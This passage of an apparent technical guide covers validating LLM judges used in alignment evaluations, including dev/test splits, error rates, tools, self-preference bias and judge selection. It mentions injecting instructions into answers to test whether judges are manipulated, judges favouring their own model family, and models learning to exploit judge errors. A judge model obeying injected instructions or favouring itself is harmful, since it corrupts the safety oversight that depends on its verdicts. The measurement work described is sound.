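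The remedy is to split the labelled transcripts into a development set and a test set before tuning begins. The team uses the development set to read the judge's errors, choose between prompts and pick examples to include in the prompt. It uses the test set once, to evaluate the final judge. If it changes the prompt after seeing the test result, it needs a new test set. Both sets should contain violations, and near-copies of a conversation should go in the same set. The calibration set for a Rogan-Gladen correction also has to be separate from the development set, or the judge's error rates will look too low.

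AlignEval, a web app from October 2024, makes this split automatically. Yan argues in *AlignEval* that people should read outputs before they write criteria, so the app doesn't run a judge until the user has labelled 20 items as pass or fail. It then reports precision, recall (another name for sensitivity), F1, κ and the counts used to calculate them. After 50 labels, it can try new prompts on a development set and run the best one on a test set. Yan has published the code. AlignEval records a failure as 1, whereas the examples for *judgy* use 1 for a pass, so a team that moves its AlignEval labels into *judgy* unchanged may get a corrected failure rate when it expects a pass rate.

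In Yan's example, tuning raised F1 from 0.571 to 0.722 on the development set, and the judge then scored 0.727 on the test set. This is less impressive than it looks, because F1 ignores the items that a judge correctly passes:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)

If the development set had 25 items, the size Yan mentions, an F1 of 0.722 would require 13 correct flags, 2 correct passes and 10 errors. The judge would then be right 60% of the time, and a judge that flagged every item would score at least 0.68. On a test set of 25 items, an F1 of 0.727 could mean three, six or nine errors. Yan warns that sets this small can give unstable results, and Yan's *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* recommends collecting 50 to 100 failures. If violations occur in 5% of transcripts, finding 50 by random sampling takes about 1,000 transcripts.

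Commercial platforms now offer similar features. LangChain's *Introducing Align Evals* describes one in LangSmith and credits an article by Yan as the inspiration. Arize AX has an assistant that revises a judge automatically and, according to Arize, stops once agreement with human labels reaches an "ideal" 75–85%. On the team's labelled transcripts, a judge that never flags anything would already meet this target. AX's workflow also checks precision and recall for each label, which would expose such a judge. The team would still need a separate test set, because the assistant may stop at a version of the judge that reached the target by chance.

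### What other platforms show

Phoenix is a separate Arize product with published source code. Arize's *LLM jury* describes a Phoenix jury in which several models answer the same prompt. The explanation for each combined verdict lists every model's answer and any errors, and a breakdown shows how often the models agree across the dataset. TruLens' *LLM Jury* adds a similar breakdown to its dashboard. The *judges* library on PyPI combines the votes of several judges into one verdict. Evidently AI's *Is this email okay?* (2025) is a tutorial, with open-source code, that uses GPT, Claude and Gemini to judge the tone of AI-written work emails.

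These breakdowns help people find transcripts worth reading, but they show agreement between models, not accuracy. TruLens cites research reporting that juries substantially improve reliability. However, Yang and colleagues measured correlated errors, which suggest the gain can be small.

Whether a team runs its judge in Langfuse, MLflow, Inspect or another platform, it can compare human labels with verdicts by making the plots below from a table with one row per verdict. The columns should include the human label, the verdict, the date, the judge's version, and features such as language and length.

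### Useful plots and what they can hide

A confusion matrix shows false alarms and misses separately, but its percentages depend on whether each count is divided by its row or column total. Judge A's 14 correct flags are 70% of the actual violations (its sensitivity) and 64% of the transcripts it flagged (its precision). If the colours represent counts, the 72 correctly passed transcripts stand out and the six misses are hard to see. The matrix also doesn't show which transcripts the judge got wrong. Two judges with identical matrices may miss the same six violations or six different ones, and one could catch what the other misses only if the violations are different.

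Score histograms quickly show whether a judge avoids the extremes or is more lenient than people, but not whether it scores each transcript correctly. If people and a judge score the same ten transcripts and each use every score from 1 to 5 twice, their histograms are identical, even if they disagree on every transcript. A grid that plots human scores against the judge's scores would show the disagreement.

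A heatmap of judges and tests, like the one in the harness by Dev and colleagues, is useful for spotting a test that many judges fail. A cell looks the same whether it represents 10 items or 1,000, so each cell should also show the number of items.

Plotting agreement by subgroup can reveal the kind of pattern in the opening example. Suppose judge A catches 12 of 13 violations in short conversations but only 2 of 7 in long ones. The 95% intervals, 67% to 99% and 8% to 64%, don't overlap, and a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But if the team compared ten features and reported only the most striking one, the chance of finding such a difference in at least one of them would be up to about 7%, so the team should check the pattern on new transcripts before relying on it.

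Plots of cost against accuracy usually leave out the cost of human review. In 1,000 transcripts with 200 violations, judge A raises 80 false alarms, while a judge with a specificity of 0.95 would raise 40. If a person needs five minutes to dismiss each one, the second judge saves more than three hours, which could easily outweigh a higher price per verdict.

A plot of the flag rate over time can show that the rate has changed, but not why. If it rises from 15% to 20%, the model under test may have become worse, users may have asked for different things, or a provider may have updated the judge. To check the judge, the team can run it on the same 100 labelled transcripts every week and count how many verdicts change. This is more useful than comparing the total number of flags, because five new flags and five lost ones cancel out. If repeated runs normally differ on two transcripts and this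 week's run differs from last week's on nine, the judge has probably changed. This test can't show how well the judge handles new kinds of conversation, so people also need to label some recent transcripts.

### Small packages

According to its PyPI page, the Python package *juryrig* tests for position bias, verbosity bias and inconsistent scores. It also inserts instructions to the judge into bad answers to see whether their scores rise. Its position test handles ties sensibly, because it counts a change from a tie to a winner as a flip but leaves ties out of the share of wins for the first slot. If human labels are available, *juryrig* can also measure calibration, which is how closely a judge's confidence matches how often it is right. But a well-calibrated judge can still be useless. For example, if 20% of transcripts contain violations, a judge that gives every transcript a 20% chance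 of containing one has no calibration error but can't distinguish the transcripts with violations from the rest.

Two of *juryrig*'s defaults could mislead users. The basic command tests a simulated judge bundled with the package unless the user names a provider. The command that compares several judges has them score only the good answer in each case. Competent judges will mostly give these answers high scores, so κ can be low even when the judges rarely disagree.

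The developer has tested *juryrig* on simulated judges with known flaws and offers 12 synthetic scenarios. These tests can show that the code detects the flaws it was built to detect, but not that its default thresholds suit real judges.

According to its PyPI page, *Konkord* ranks models by pairwise comparison and checks its judge against human labels. A person labels some of the same pairs without seeing which models wrote the answers or which answer the judge preferred. PyPI's *judge-bench* page lists synthetic tests for position bias, verbosity bias, self-preference, rewording, anchoring and calibration, with results ready for plotting. The package caches repeated calls, which could spoil a test-retest check.

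### Inventory of tools

The table leaves out the commercial platforms and software that mainly runs judges. A year without a version number is the year of the paper or announcement. Licences can change between versions, so a team should check the licence of the version it installs.

| Tool | Evidence | Human labels | Main output or plot | Release and licence | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
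| Judge's Verdict | Agreement | Supplied | Leaderboard | 2025 | 54 models |
| Alternative annotator test | Agreement | Needed, from three or more people | Pass or fail, share of wins | 2025 | 6 models, 10 datasets |
| Metric Match | Agreement | Needed for a chosen subset | Items to label, estimated agreement | 2026 | 15 datasets |
| *judgy* | Correction | Needed | Corrected rate, interval | – | Example with 8 labelled items |
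| Code by Lee and colleagues | Correction | Needed | Corrected rate, interval | 2026 | Simulations, Chatbot Arena |
| PPI code by Chen, Lu and colleagues | Correction | Needed | Comparison of methods | 2026 | Simulations, Chatbot Arena |
| cje-eval | Correction | Needed for some items | Corrected scores, audit | 2025 | 4,961 prompts, with GPT-5 as the reference |
| Item response theory code | Label-free | Not needed for the first phase | Consistency and reliability scores | 2026 | 7 judges |
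| *juryrig* | Label-free, perturbation | Only for calibration | Flip rate, table of κ values | 0.3.1, October 2026, MIT | Simulated judges |
| *judge-bench* | Label-free, perturbation | – | Plot-ready summaries | – | – |
| Judge Reliability Harness | Perturbation | Useful | Heatmap | February 2026, MIT | 4 benchmarks, mostly 10 items per test |
| BabelJudge | Perturbation | Not needed | Separate and combined scores | 2026 | 1 judge, 4 languages |
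| JudgeBench | Benchmark | Not needed (automatic labels) | Accuracy in both orders | 2024 | 350 pairs |
| RewardBench 2 | Benchmark | Not needed (labels supplied) | Leaderboard | 2025 | 113 reward models |
| LLM Comparator | Inspection | Not used | Histogram, win rates, groups of reasons | 2024 | 6 users |
| EvalGen | Inspection, agreement | Needed | Confusion matrix, table of verdicts | 2024 | 9 users, 2 datasets |
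| AlignEval | Inspection, agreement | Needed | Error counts, F1, κ | October 2024 | Developer's example |
| EvalAssist | Inspection, label-free | Optional | Expected and actual verdicts, position warning | 1.0.5, November 2025 | 15 users |
| Phoenix and TruLens juries | Label-free | Not needed | Verdicts by model | – | – |
| *Konkord* | Agreement | Needed | Agreement with blind labels | – | – |

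## How alignment evaluations have checked their judges

Many published alignment evaluations rely on an LLM judge, and some describe how the researchers checked it. Among recent examples, *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or claiming human feelings. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tests whether models refuse to help with research misconduct. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents reveal private information in the messages they write for users.

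The other two are open-source tools. In *Petri* (Anthropic, 2025), an "auditor" model holds long conversations with the model under test, and a judge scores the transcripts. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) generates many scenarios for a single behaviour and scores each transcript from 1 to 10.

| Evaluation | Judges compared | Human labels | Agreement | Judge used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
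| EUDAIMONIA | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 | 90 responses, later 180 more, two people each | κ of 0.71 (0.76 between people), then 0.65 (0.73) | Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers used while writing the rubrics |
| SciIntBench | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | 997 responses, three people each | κ of 0.86 and 0.87 with the majority | GPT-5.5, because it returned more valid verdicts |
| PrivacyAlign | Two GPT and two Gemini models | 60 responses, labelled by the authors | Mean κ of 0.45 for leaks, 0.54 with human annotations in the prompt | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged |
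| Bloom | 11 models | 40 transcripts, labelled by the developers | Rank correlation of 0.86 | Claude Opus 4.1, which had the highest correlation |
| Petri | Five models | Users should review a small set | – | All five, averaged to reduce bias |

### Contested definitions

In EUDAIMONIA, Claude's agreement with people (κ = 0.71) is close to people's agreement with each other (0.76), but both figures include responses that people disputed, where a judge has to match one person and contradict the other. The published percentages imply that the two people agreed on 80 of the 90 responses, and that Claude and Gemini each matched the shared label on 73 of those 80 and GPT-5.4 on 68. In the second study, which used 20 responses for each of nine requirements, people agreed on 156 of 180. Claude matched them on 136 of those 156, Gemini on 131 and GPT-5.4 on 117. The difference between Claude and Gemini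 is too small to show which agrees better with people, but GPT-5.4 did worse in both studies.

The results for each requirement show two different problems. On speech that imitates human casualness, people disagreed about 5 of the 20 responses, but Claude matched them on 14 of the other 15, so the problem is an unclear definition rather than the judge. On flattery, people disagreed about only 2 of the 20, but Claude matched them on 13 of the other 18, and the other two judges did slightly worse. Claude's agreement rate there is 72%, with a wide 95% interval of 49% to 88% because there were so few responses. Huang and colleagues report flattery as one of the three most common violations, at 54% of checks, so one of their main findings depends on a verdict that their judge may often get wrong.

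In PrivacyAlign, the human labels for omissions are doubtful. Annotators marked whether each message leaked private information and whether it omitted something the task needed. Their κ was 0.56 for leaks but only 0.12 for omissions. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low figure largely to the base rate, because annotators marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting something. But two people who each marked 16.5% of responses at random would agree 72% of the time, barely less than the observed 76%. When one annotator marked an omission, another marked the same response only about 27% of the time, compared with about 81% for leaks. The annotators could see the two competing messages but not the emails and stored memories the agent had worked from, so they mostly noticed an omission when the other message contained the missing detail, a problem that better instructions alone would not fix.

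Petri's default judge scores 36 qualities, including a general one called "misaligned behavior", which Anthropic expects reasonable people to define differently. Judges sometimes flagged transcripts for misaligned behavior against the rubric's instructions. Adding other qualities, such as "disappointing behavior", sometimes reduced the problem, apparently because the judge could record a concern there instead. Anthropic's evidence for this is informal, but a team could easily test it by adding a "worth reading, not a violation" option and checking whether false alarms fall.

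### Agreement that varies with the request

SciIntBench has the largest human audit of the five evaluations. Each of its 270 scenarios has five wordings. Four are more or less open requests for help with misconduct, and the fifth is a request for legitimate help in the same situation. Three people labelled about 200 responses to each type of wording.

The overall κ of 0.857 overstates how well GPT-5.5 agreed with people on the misconduct requests. Responses to those requests are labeled "compliance" or "refusal", while responses to legitimate requests are labeled "helpful compliance" or "false refusal". The published figures are consistent with a calculation that pools all four labels. The judge only has to choose within the pair that applies, so pooling gives it credit for a distinction it never had to make. This puts chance agreement at about 0.36, compared with 0.50 for two labels used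 equally often, and so raises κ. On the 797 responses to misconduct requests, GPT-5.5 matched the majority human label on 707 (88.7%), for a κ of about 0.77. The same calculation gives a κ of about 0.81 between pairs of people.

| Wording | Typical request | GPT-5.5 matches majority | κ | All three people agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | Asks whether or how to do something openly wrong | 87.5% | 0.62 | 79.5% |
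| Overt | Tells the model to do it | 93.0% | 0.86 | 92.5% |
| Covert | Asks how to do it, in innocent terms | 77.7% | 0.55 | 77.2% |
| Most covert | Tells the model to do it, in innocent terms | 96.5% | 0.91 | 94.0% |
| Benign | Asks for legitimate help | 99.0% | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Agreement was lowest on the covert requests but very high on the most covert ones, so disguise alone can't explain the low agreement. A more likely explanation is what the request asks for. The two wordings with the lowest agreement mostly ask for advice, and a model can warn a researcher against hiding data while also suggesting a kinder way to describe the gap. Reasonable readers could call that response compliance or refusal. The other two misconduct wordings ask for a finished product, such as a table row with invented values, and it is usually obvious whether the model wrote it.

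The judge's disagreements with people affect some of the paper's findings more than others. The average refusal rate was 79.4% for the most overt requests and 28.3% for the most covert. Even if all the disagreements had exaggerated this gap, about 35 of the 51 points would remain. The gap between overt requests (55.5%) and covert ones (45.4%) is 10 points, and the judge disagreed with people on 22% of the covert responses. Meguimtsop and colleagues don't report how many of those errors were missed refusals and how many false refusals, so the true gap could be much larger or could disappear.

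*A Coin Flip for Safety* argued that differences in style between models can mislead safety judges, and in SciIntBench the Gemini models' responses look different by design. The researchers limited most responses to 400 tokens, and Gemini models used much of that on reasoning, which cut some answers short. The researchers therefore told Gemini models to begin with "Proceeding" or "Not proceeding", and told the judge to rely mainly on this label when there was little else to read. The label could mislead the judge, because a model can say it is proceeding and then give harmless advice. The audit contains about 62 responses from each of the 16 models, enough for a rough check of whether the judge was less accurate on Gemini's, but the paper reports agreement only by wording, not by model.

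### Missing verdicts

A judge may also return no verdict because it refuses to discuss harmful material or writes something the parser cannot read. SciIntBench counts both as missing. Claude Opus 4.7 returned no valid verdict on 979 of the 21,600 responses, compared with 108 for GPT-5.5, so the researchers chose GPT-5.5. Claude's verdict was missing for 7.0% of responses to the most covert requests and 3.1% of responses to the most overt, so the gaps were not random.

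Missing verdicts also affect the comparison with people. Claude's κ was slightly higher than GPT-5.5's (0.868 against 0.857), but Claude's figure excludes 24 responses it did not label, 13 of them to covert requests, the hardest group. If those count as errors, Claude matched people on 89.3% of responses and GPT-5.5 on 90.8%. A team that compares judges should count missing verdicts as errors, or at least score both judges on the same items.

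### Rare violations and long transcripts

When violations are rare, researchers have to search for them, often with a language model. Huang and colleagues started with 1.4 million English opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Two cheaper models and then Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed these down to 1,047 candidates, and the researchers kept 322. They added 647 rewritten messages, each of which had drawn a response that Claude judged a violation. Claude also labelled responses from three older models to decide which requirements to check for each message.

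The same model therefore helped choose the test items and graded the results. If Claude never recognizes a certain kind of flattery, the benchmark is unlikely to include messages that provoke it, and the human check can't reveal the gap because it samples only from the benchmark. PrivacyAlign used a similar filter, keeping a pair of messages only if three models all found both messages sensible and agreed that at least one leaked something. This removes many of the ambiguous cases on which judges would disagree with people. The transcript team can avoid this problem by having people read some transcripts that no model has selected.

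Long transcripts make human labels expensive, and Petri's transcripts often run to tens of thousands of tokens. Petri's judge first extracts relevant quotations and then bases its summary on them, which Anthropic says substantially reduces invented details.

Bloom's developers labelled only 40 transcripts across 12 behaviours, or three or four per behaviour. Claude Opus 4.1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their scores (95% interval roughly 0.75 to 0.92), ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75 (roughly 0.57 to 0.86). These intervals overlap, so the labels give only moderate support for preferring Opus 4.1. The comparison also favoured these two models over the other nine candidates, because the developers had refined the shared prompts by fixing the two models' mistakes, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

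A correlation is also not well suited to Bloom's main figure, the share of transcripts that score at least 7, because it doesn't detect a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient. The developers therefore grouped the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with them most consistently on low and high scores, and they found no systematic error in the few cases where one gave a low score and the other a high one.

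Bloom's developers also tested it in a way that needs far fewer labels. They wrote ten system prompts that each gave a model an odd habit, such as promoting itself. They hid these prompts from the judge and compared 50 conversations with each altered model to 50 with the normal version. Bloom's scores clearly separated the two for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, and when the developers read those transcripts, they found that the normal model promoted itself about as often. This is like a perturbation test applied to a whole model, but it tests the scenarios and the judge together. A habit induced by a system prompt is also probably easier to detect than one that appears occasionally by itself.

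The developers also scored 50 transcripts five times each, bypassing prompt caching. Scores from Claude judges, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed between runs, while GPT-5's varied considerably, which is a reason to run GPT-5 more than once.

### Putting human annotations in the judge's prompt

Tamber and colleagues used human labels to help the judge as well as to test it. For each task, people had compared two messages, marked what each one leaked or omitted, and explained why. When the judge assessed a new message for the same task, the researchers included the two older messages and all their annotations in its prompt. They instructed the judge to treat the annotations as guidance, since annotators can miss things.

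With the annotations, the mean κ between pairs of judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks. Some of that rise was to be expected, because judges that read the same notes will agree more even if the notes are wrong. The comparison with labels that the authors made themselves is more informative:

| Judge | κ for leaks, no annotations | With annotations for the other message | With annotations for both messages |
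|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The middle column is closer to real use than the last column, where the judge could read what people had said about the message it was judging. In the middle column, κ rose for all four judges, by 0.06 to 0.13. This improvement is plausible but not established, because all four judged the same 60 messages and the standard error of each κ is about 0.1. The majority label of the ordinary annotators had a κ of 0.62.

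For the final evaluation, the researchers averaged the scores from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 had the highest κ in the middle column and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest, so agreement with the authors can't explain the choice of both.

The method suits evaluations that give every new model the same tasks, because people only have to annotate each task once. It doesn't help when every conversation is new.

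### Whether judges favour their own developer's models

Huang and colleagues separated self-preference from real differences in quality by having three judges from different companies score exactly the same responses. Any real differences then affect all three judges equally. The table shows the violation rates that each judge reported for five of the models:

| Model under test | Developer | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
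|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 13.6% | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 19.5% | 26.0% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 28.5% | 41.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 33.1% | 44.9% | 30.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 57.2% | 60.4% | 50.5% |

As a judge, Claude was more lenient than GPT-5.4 towards every model, and the gap was 5.6 points larger for Anthropic's models than for the others. This difference is not clear evidence of favouritism, because Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Anthropic didn't make, has a similar violation rate to the recent Claude Opus models and shows almost the same gap between the two judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave the Claude Opus models nearly the same violation rates as Claude did, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to favour Claude. The researchers conclude that any bias is at most a few points, with about 4 points unexplained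 in the comparison with GPT-5.4.

Those 4 points could come from Claude rating Claude models too high or from GPT-5.4 rating them too low. Comparing the judges can't show which, so the researchers would need human labels for enough responses from each developer's models. Those labels would also allow the stricter test in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, which is based on equally poor answers.

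SciIntBench found even less bias. GPT-5.5 labeled responses as refusals 0.98 percentage points more often than Claude Opus 4.7 did when judging OpenAI's models, and 0.10 points more often when judging Anthropic's. The first difference has a p-value of 0.042, which would not be significant after correcting for two tests, and a bias of one point would hardly matter in a benchmark where refusal rates range from 28% to 79%.

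Anthropic reports "slight evidence" that some of Petri's judges favour their own model family, and averages scores from five judges to reduce the effect. The judges are two Claude models, two OpenAI models and one Google model. If each judge added 5 points to its own family's scores, the average would rise by 2 points for Claude and OpenAI models, by 1 point for Gemini models and not at all for Grok models. Averaging therefore shrinks the bias but still disadvantages developers without a judge. Excluding judges from the evaluated model's own family would remove the bonus, but different models would then have different judges, and some judges are stricter than others.

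Bloom also measured self-preference directly, by asking models to make subjective choices in which one option was tied to themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less when it could reason for longer, with the biggest drop between medium and high effort. It increasingly noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, rather than choosing the other options more evenly. The test doesn't control for whether the model's own option was the best one, but it suggests that a judge that recognizes its own developer's model may give no verdict instead of a generous one.

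### Error rates and changes of judge

These evaluations mainly report κ values, percentages of agreement and correlations. None of these figures gives the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which readers would need to correct a published rate for the judge's errors. The omission matters most in EUDAIMONIA, where Claude Opus 5.5 violates 28.5%, 29.3% or 41.2% of checks depending on the judge. Huang and colleagues warn against comparing rates from different judges. The rankings depend much less on the judge, with correlations of at least 0.96 between judges. The researchers already have human labels for 270 responses, so they could publish the counts of true and false positives and negatives behind each agreement figure.

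Changing the judge between two editions of an evaluation can cause jumps of the same size. Anthropic reports that Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its *Petri 2.0* (2026) announced 70 new scenarios. According to a third-party page titled *Petri*, three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, scored the transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview. If so, a difference between Mythos Preview's scores and those of a 2025 model could come from the model, the scenarios or the judges.

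EUDAIMONIA handled this better by keeping Claude Opus 4.6 as its main judge when it added four models released in September 2026, although newer models were available. The researchers had also saved every response, so the other two judges could score the old and new models together. When a provider retires a judge, a team that has saved its transcripts can likewise rescore old and new models together with one more run.

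## Choosing a judge and reporting its reliability

A judge that suits one purpose can be a poor choice for another, so a team should decide how it will use the verdicts before it compares judges. The team may want to estimate how often a model commits violations, find rare violations for people to review, rank several models, or train a model on the verdicts.

### What each use requires

To estimate a violation rate, a team needs to know the judge's error rates on transcripts like those it will label. Even an error-prone judge can be useful if those rates are stable, because the team can correct for them. When the goal is to find rare violations, sensitivity matters most, since nobody will read a transcript that the judge passes. Specificity determines how many harmless transcripts people have to read.

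A judge that gives many wrong verdicts can still rank systems well if it makes the same errors about every system. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 judges: ten language models with four output formats each, and eight reward models. The judges scored 63 systems' responses to 500 prompts, and the resulting rankings were compared with Chatbot Arena's human ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of systems the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. The best judge reached 0.83, so it reversed about one pair in 12.

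Judges with better scores on RewardBench, which tests individual verdicts, weren't always better at ranking systems. The output format mattered nearly as much as the model. Most judges overrated one system, Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. They underrated a version of GPT-4 that was 27th in the human ranking, giving it a median rank of 38th. Errors that consistently affect one system distort a ranking more than the same number of errors spread evenly across systems.

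The judges that ranked systems better also tended to exaggerate the differences between them. When people preferred one system to another about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time. Exaggeration makes it easier to order the systems from a small sample, but the win rates would mislead readers about the size of the differences.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares five newer judges with human votes on 4,000 pairs of responses from nine systems. The judges' median κ with the votes was only 0.22, yet two of them ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of systems as people did, while another reversed 15. The two low-cost judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, agreed with people better than two larger Anthropic models did, so a more expensive judge doesn't necessarily rank systems better.

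Binary verdicts make ranking safer. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that having the same error rates for every system is enough for a judge to rank systems correctly on a two-level scale, but not on a scale with three or more levels. For example, suppose a judge gives every answer that deserves a 2 the top score of 3, and scores everything else correctly. A system whose answers all deserve a 2 gets an average of 3. A system with 45% of its answers at 1 and 55% at 3 is better, with a true average of 2.1, but the judge ranks it lower because it also gets 2.1.

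For training, a judge has to tell apart different responses to the same request. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this by having GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and picking the response with the highest score. The measure of success was:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best responses − quality of random picks)

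GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but its recovery was only 21%. Much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good answers from every system. Among responses to the same prompt, it was only 0.27. GPT-5 also gave identical scores to two-thirds of the pairs it could have separated. Five other judges scored a sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation, all responses | Correlation, same prompt | Recovery |
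|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Recovery was always within six points of the same-prompt correlation, so that correlation is a useful rough guide to recovery. Landesberg's own guide is too optimistic at low correlations. It gives 0.17 as enough for 25% recovery, but GPT-5 reached only 21% with a correlation of 0.27. The reference scores appear to come from the same data as Landesberg and Narayan's earlier study, in which GPT-5 supplied the labels. If so, the results measure agreement with GPT-5 rather than with people, which could favour GPT-5.2.

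Asking GPT-5 to directly compare two responses cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. But when Landesberg had judges choose among four responses and counted the tokens they used, pairwise comparison did worse than separate scores, so a team should test the exact selection method it plans to use. In a pilot closer to real training, where all four responses came from one model, recovery was 2%, though the pilot had only 24 prompts.

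Landesberg didn't train any models. Training adds a further problem because a model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts, and the same judge would then give it a good score. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* illustrates this circularity with BM25, a keyword-search method. If BM25's top 20 results define which documents count as relevant, BM25 gets a perfect score. The article argues that a jury doesn't solve this. A team that trains a model with a judge needs human labels to evaluate the result.

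### A selection procedure

1. Write the rubric, define the positive verdict, and set the minimum sensitivity and specificity for the intended use before seeing any results.
2. Have at least two people label a random sample independently. Measure their agreement, settle the disputed cases, and divide the labels into a development set and a test set.
3. Shortlist a few judges, including a cheap one and one from a different developer than the model under test. Drop any that rank very low on a relevant benchmark.
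4. Run each judge several times on the same transcripts, and test it with neutral and meaningful edits. Drop judges that are erratic, miss obvious violations or often return no verdict.
5. Run the remaining judges once on the test set. Count both kinds of error, calculate intervals, and check important subgroups.
6. Compare total costs, including the time people spend on false alarms.
7. Freeze the chosen judge and save its raw responses.
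8. Test it again after any change.

Subgroups matter in step 5 because a good average can hide a serious weakness. In a larger test by Usami and colleagues, a judge with a strict prompt met the overall standard on 485 questions, but it picked the right answer on only 58 of the 154 questions that tested precise instruction following.

The judge's price may hardly matter in step 6. Norman and colleagues list input prices from $0.15 to $5 per million tokens in April 2026. At those prices, the input for 1,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each would cost $1.50 to $50, with output charged separately. A few hours of human review can easily cost more.

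Usami and colleagues list what to record when freezing a judge: the model's name, chat template, rubric, decoding settings, parser and serving software. A team can also keep the exact file of an open-weight model. It can't do this with a hosted model, so it has to rerun the labelled transcripts regularly to notice a change.

Version updates don't reliably improve a judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to models that graded essays. Agreement with human scores, measured by weighted κ, rose by 0.03 to 0.06 from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 0.09 to 0.13 from 4.5 to 4.6 (90% intervals). *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that after an update from Mistral 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of all scores were identical. With so many identical scores, the judge could hardly rank what it graded, even if its average score had stayed the same.

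Changes to the judge's prompt need the same check. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell a change in the judge from a change in the system under test. It uses two judge changes, a smaller model and a stricter prompt with the model unchanged. Either could make an unchanged system look better or worse.

### Choosing between judge A and judge B

Suppose judge B passes the preliminary tests and labels the same 100 transcripts as judge A. It catches more violations but raises more false alarms.

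| Measure (95% interval) | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Harmless transcripts flagged | 8 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Sensitivity | 0.70 (0.48 to 0.85) | 0.95 (0.76 to 0.99) |
| Specificity | 0.90 (0.81 to 0.95) | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.87) |
| Raw agreement | 86% | 83% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Raw agreement favours judge A, J favours judge B, and κ barely separates them. The choice depends on the use.

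Judge B is better for finding rare violations. In 1,000 transcripts with 20 violations, judge A would typically flag 112 transcripts and catch 14 violations, while judge B would flag 215 and catch 19. People would need to read 103 more transcripts to find the five extra violations, which takes almost nine hours at five minutes each. If they instead read 103 random transcripts that judge A had passed, they would find fewer than one violation on average.

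The two judges are practically tied for estimating a violation rate. If the true rate is 8.3%, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a margin of error of 11.1 percentage points with judge A and 11.4 with judge B, using the same 100 labels and 1,000 new transcripts. Judge B has the higher J, but the labels give a less precise estimate of its false-alarm rate. Judge B's estimate of the violation rate becomes slightly more precise than judge A's when the true rate is above about 11%. The team should pick the cheaper judge and spend the savings on more labels.

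Judge B is slightly better for ranking models if violations are fairly common. With 1,000 responses from each of two models whose true violation rates are 15% and 25%, the expected gap is 3.5 standard errors with judge B and 3.2 with judge A. It matters more that the judge is equally accurate on both models. If judge B's specificity were 0.80 for one model and 0.75 for the other, that difference alone could create a gap of about 4 points between two equally safe models. The team should therefore label responses from each model before relying on either judge's ranking.

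The team shouldn't choose either judge for training yet. Judge B looks better, but these 100 transcripts don't show how well it compares responses to the same request. A judge that flags every response to a question about weapons could have good sensitivity and specificity overall if most violations were about weapons, but it couldn't tell a refusal from a set of instructions. Judge B also flags one harmless response in five, so training on its verdicts could teach a model to refuse reasonable requests. The team should first test both judges on requests that have each drawn a violation and a harmless response.

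Twenty violations are too few to establish that judge B is more sensitive. If judge A also missed the one violation that judge B missed, then judge B caught five that judge A missed, and an exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.06. If judge A caught that violation, then judge B alone caught six and judge A alone caught one, and the p-value is 0.13.

If the true gap is 25 points, the team needs about 30 to 40 violations for an 80% chance of a significant result. If it is 10 points, the team needs roughly 80 to 200. Judge B is still a sensible choice for human review, because if that choice is wrong, the main consequence is some unnecessary reading, whereas choosing judge A could mean missing violations.

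### One judge or a jury

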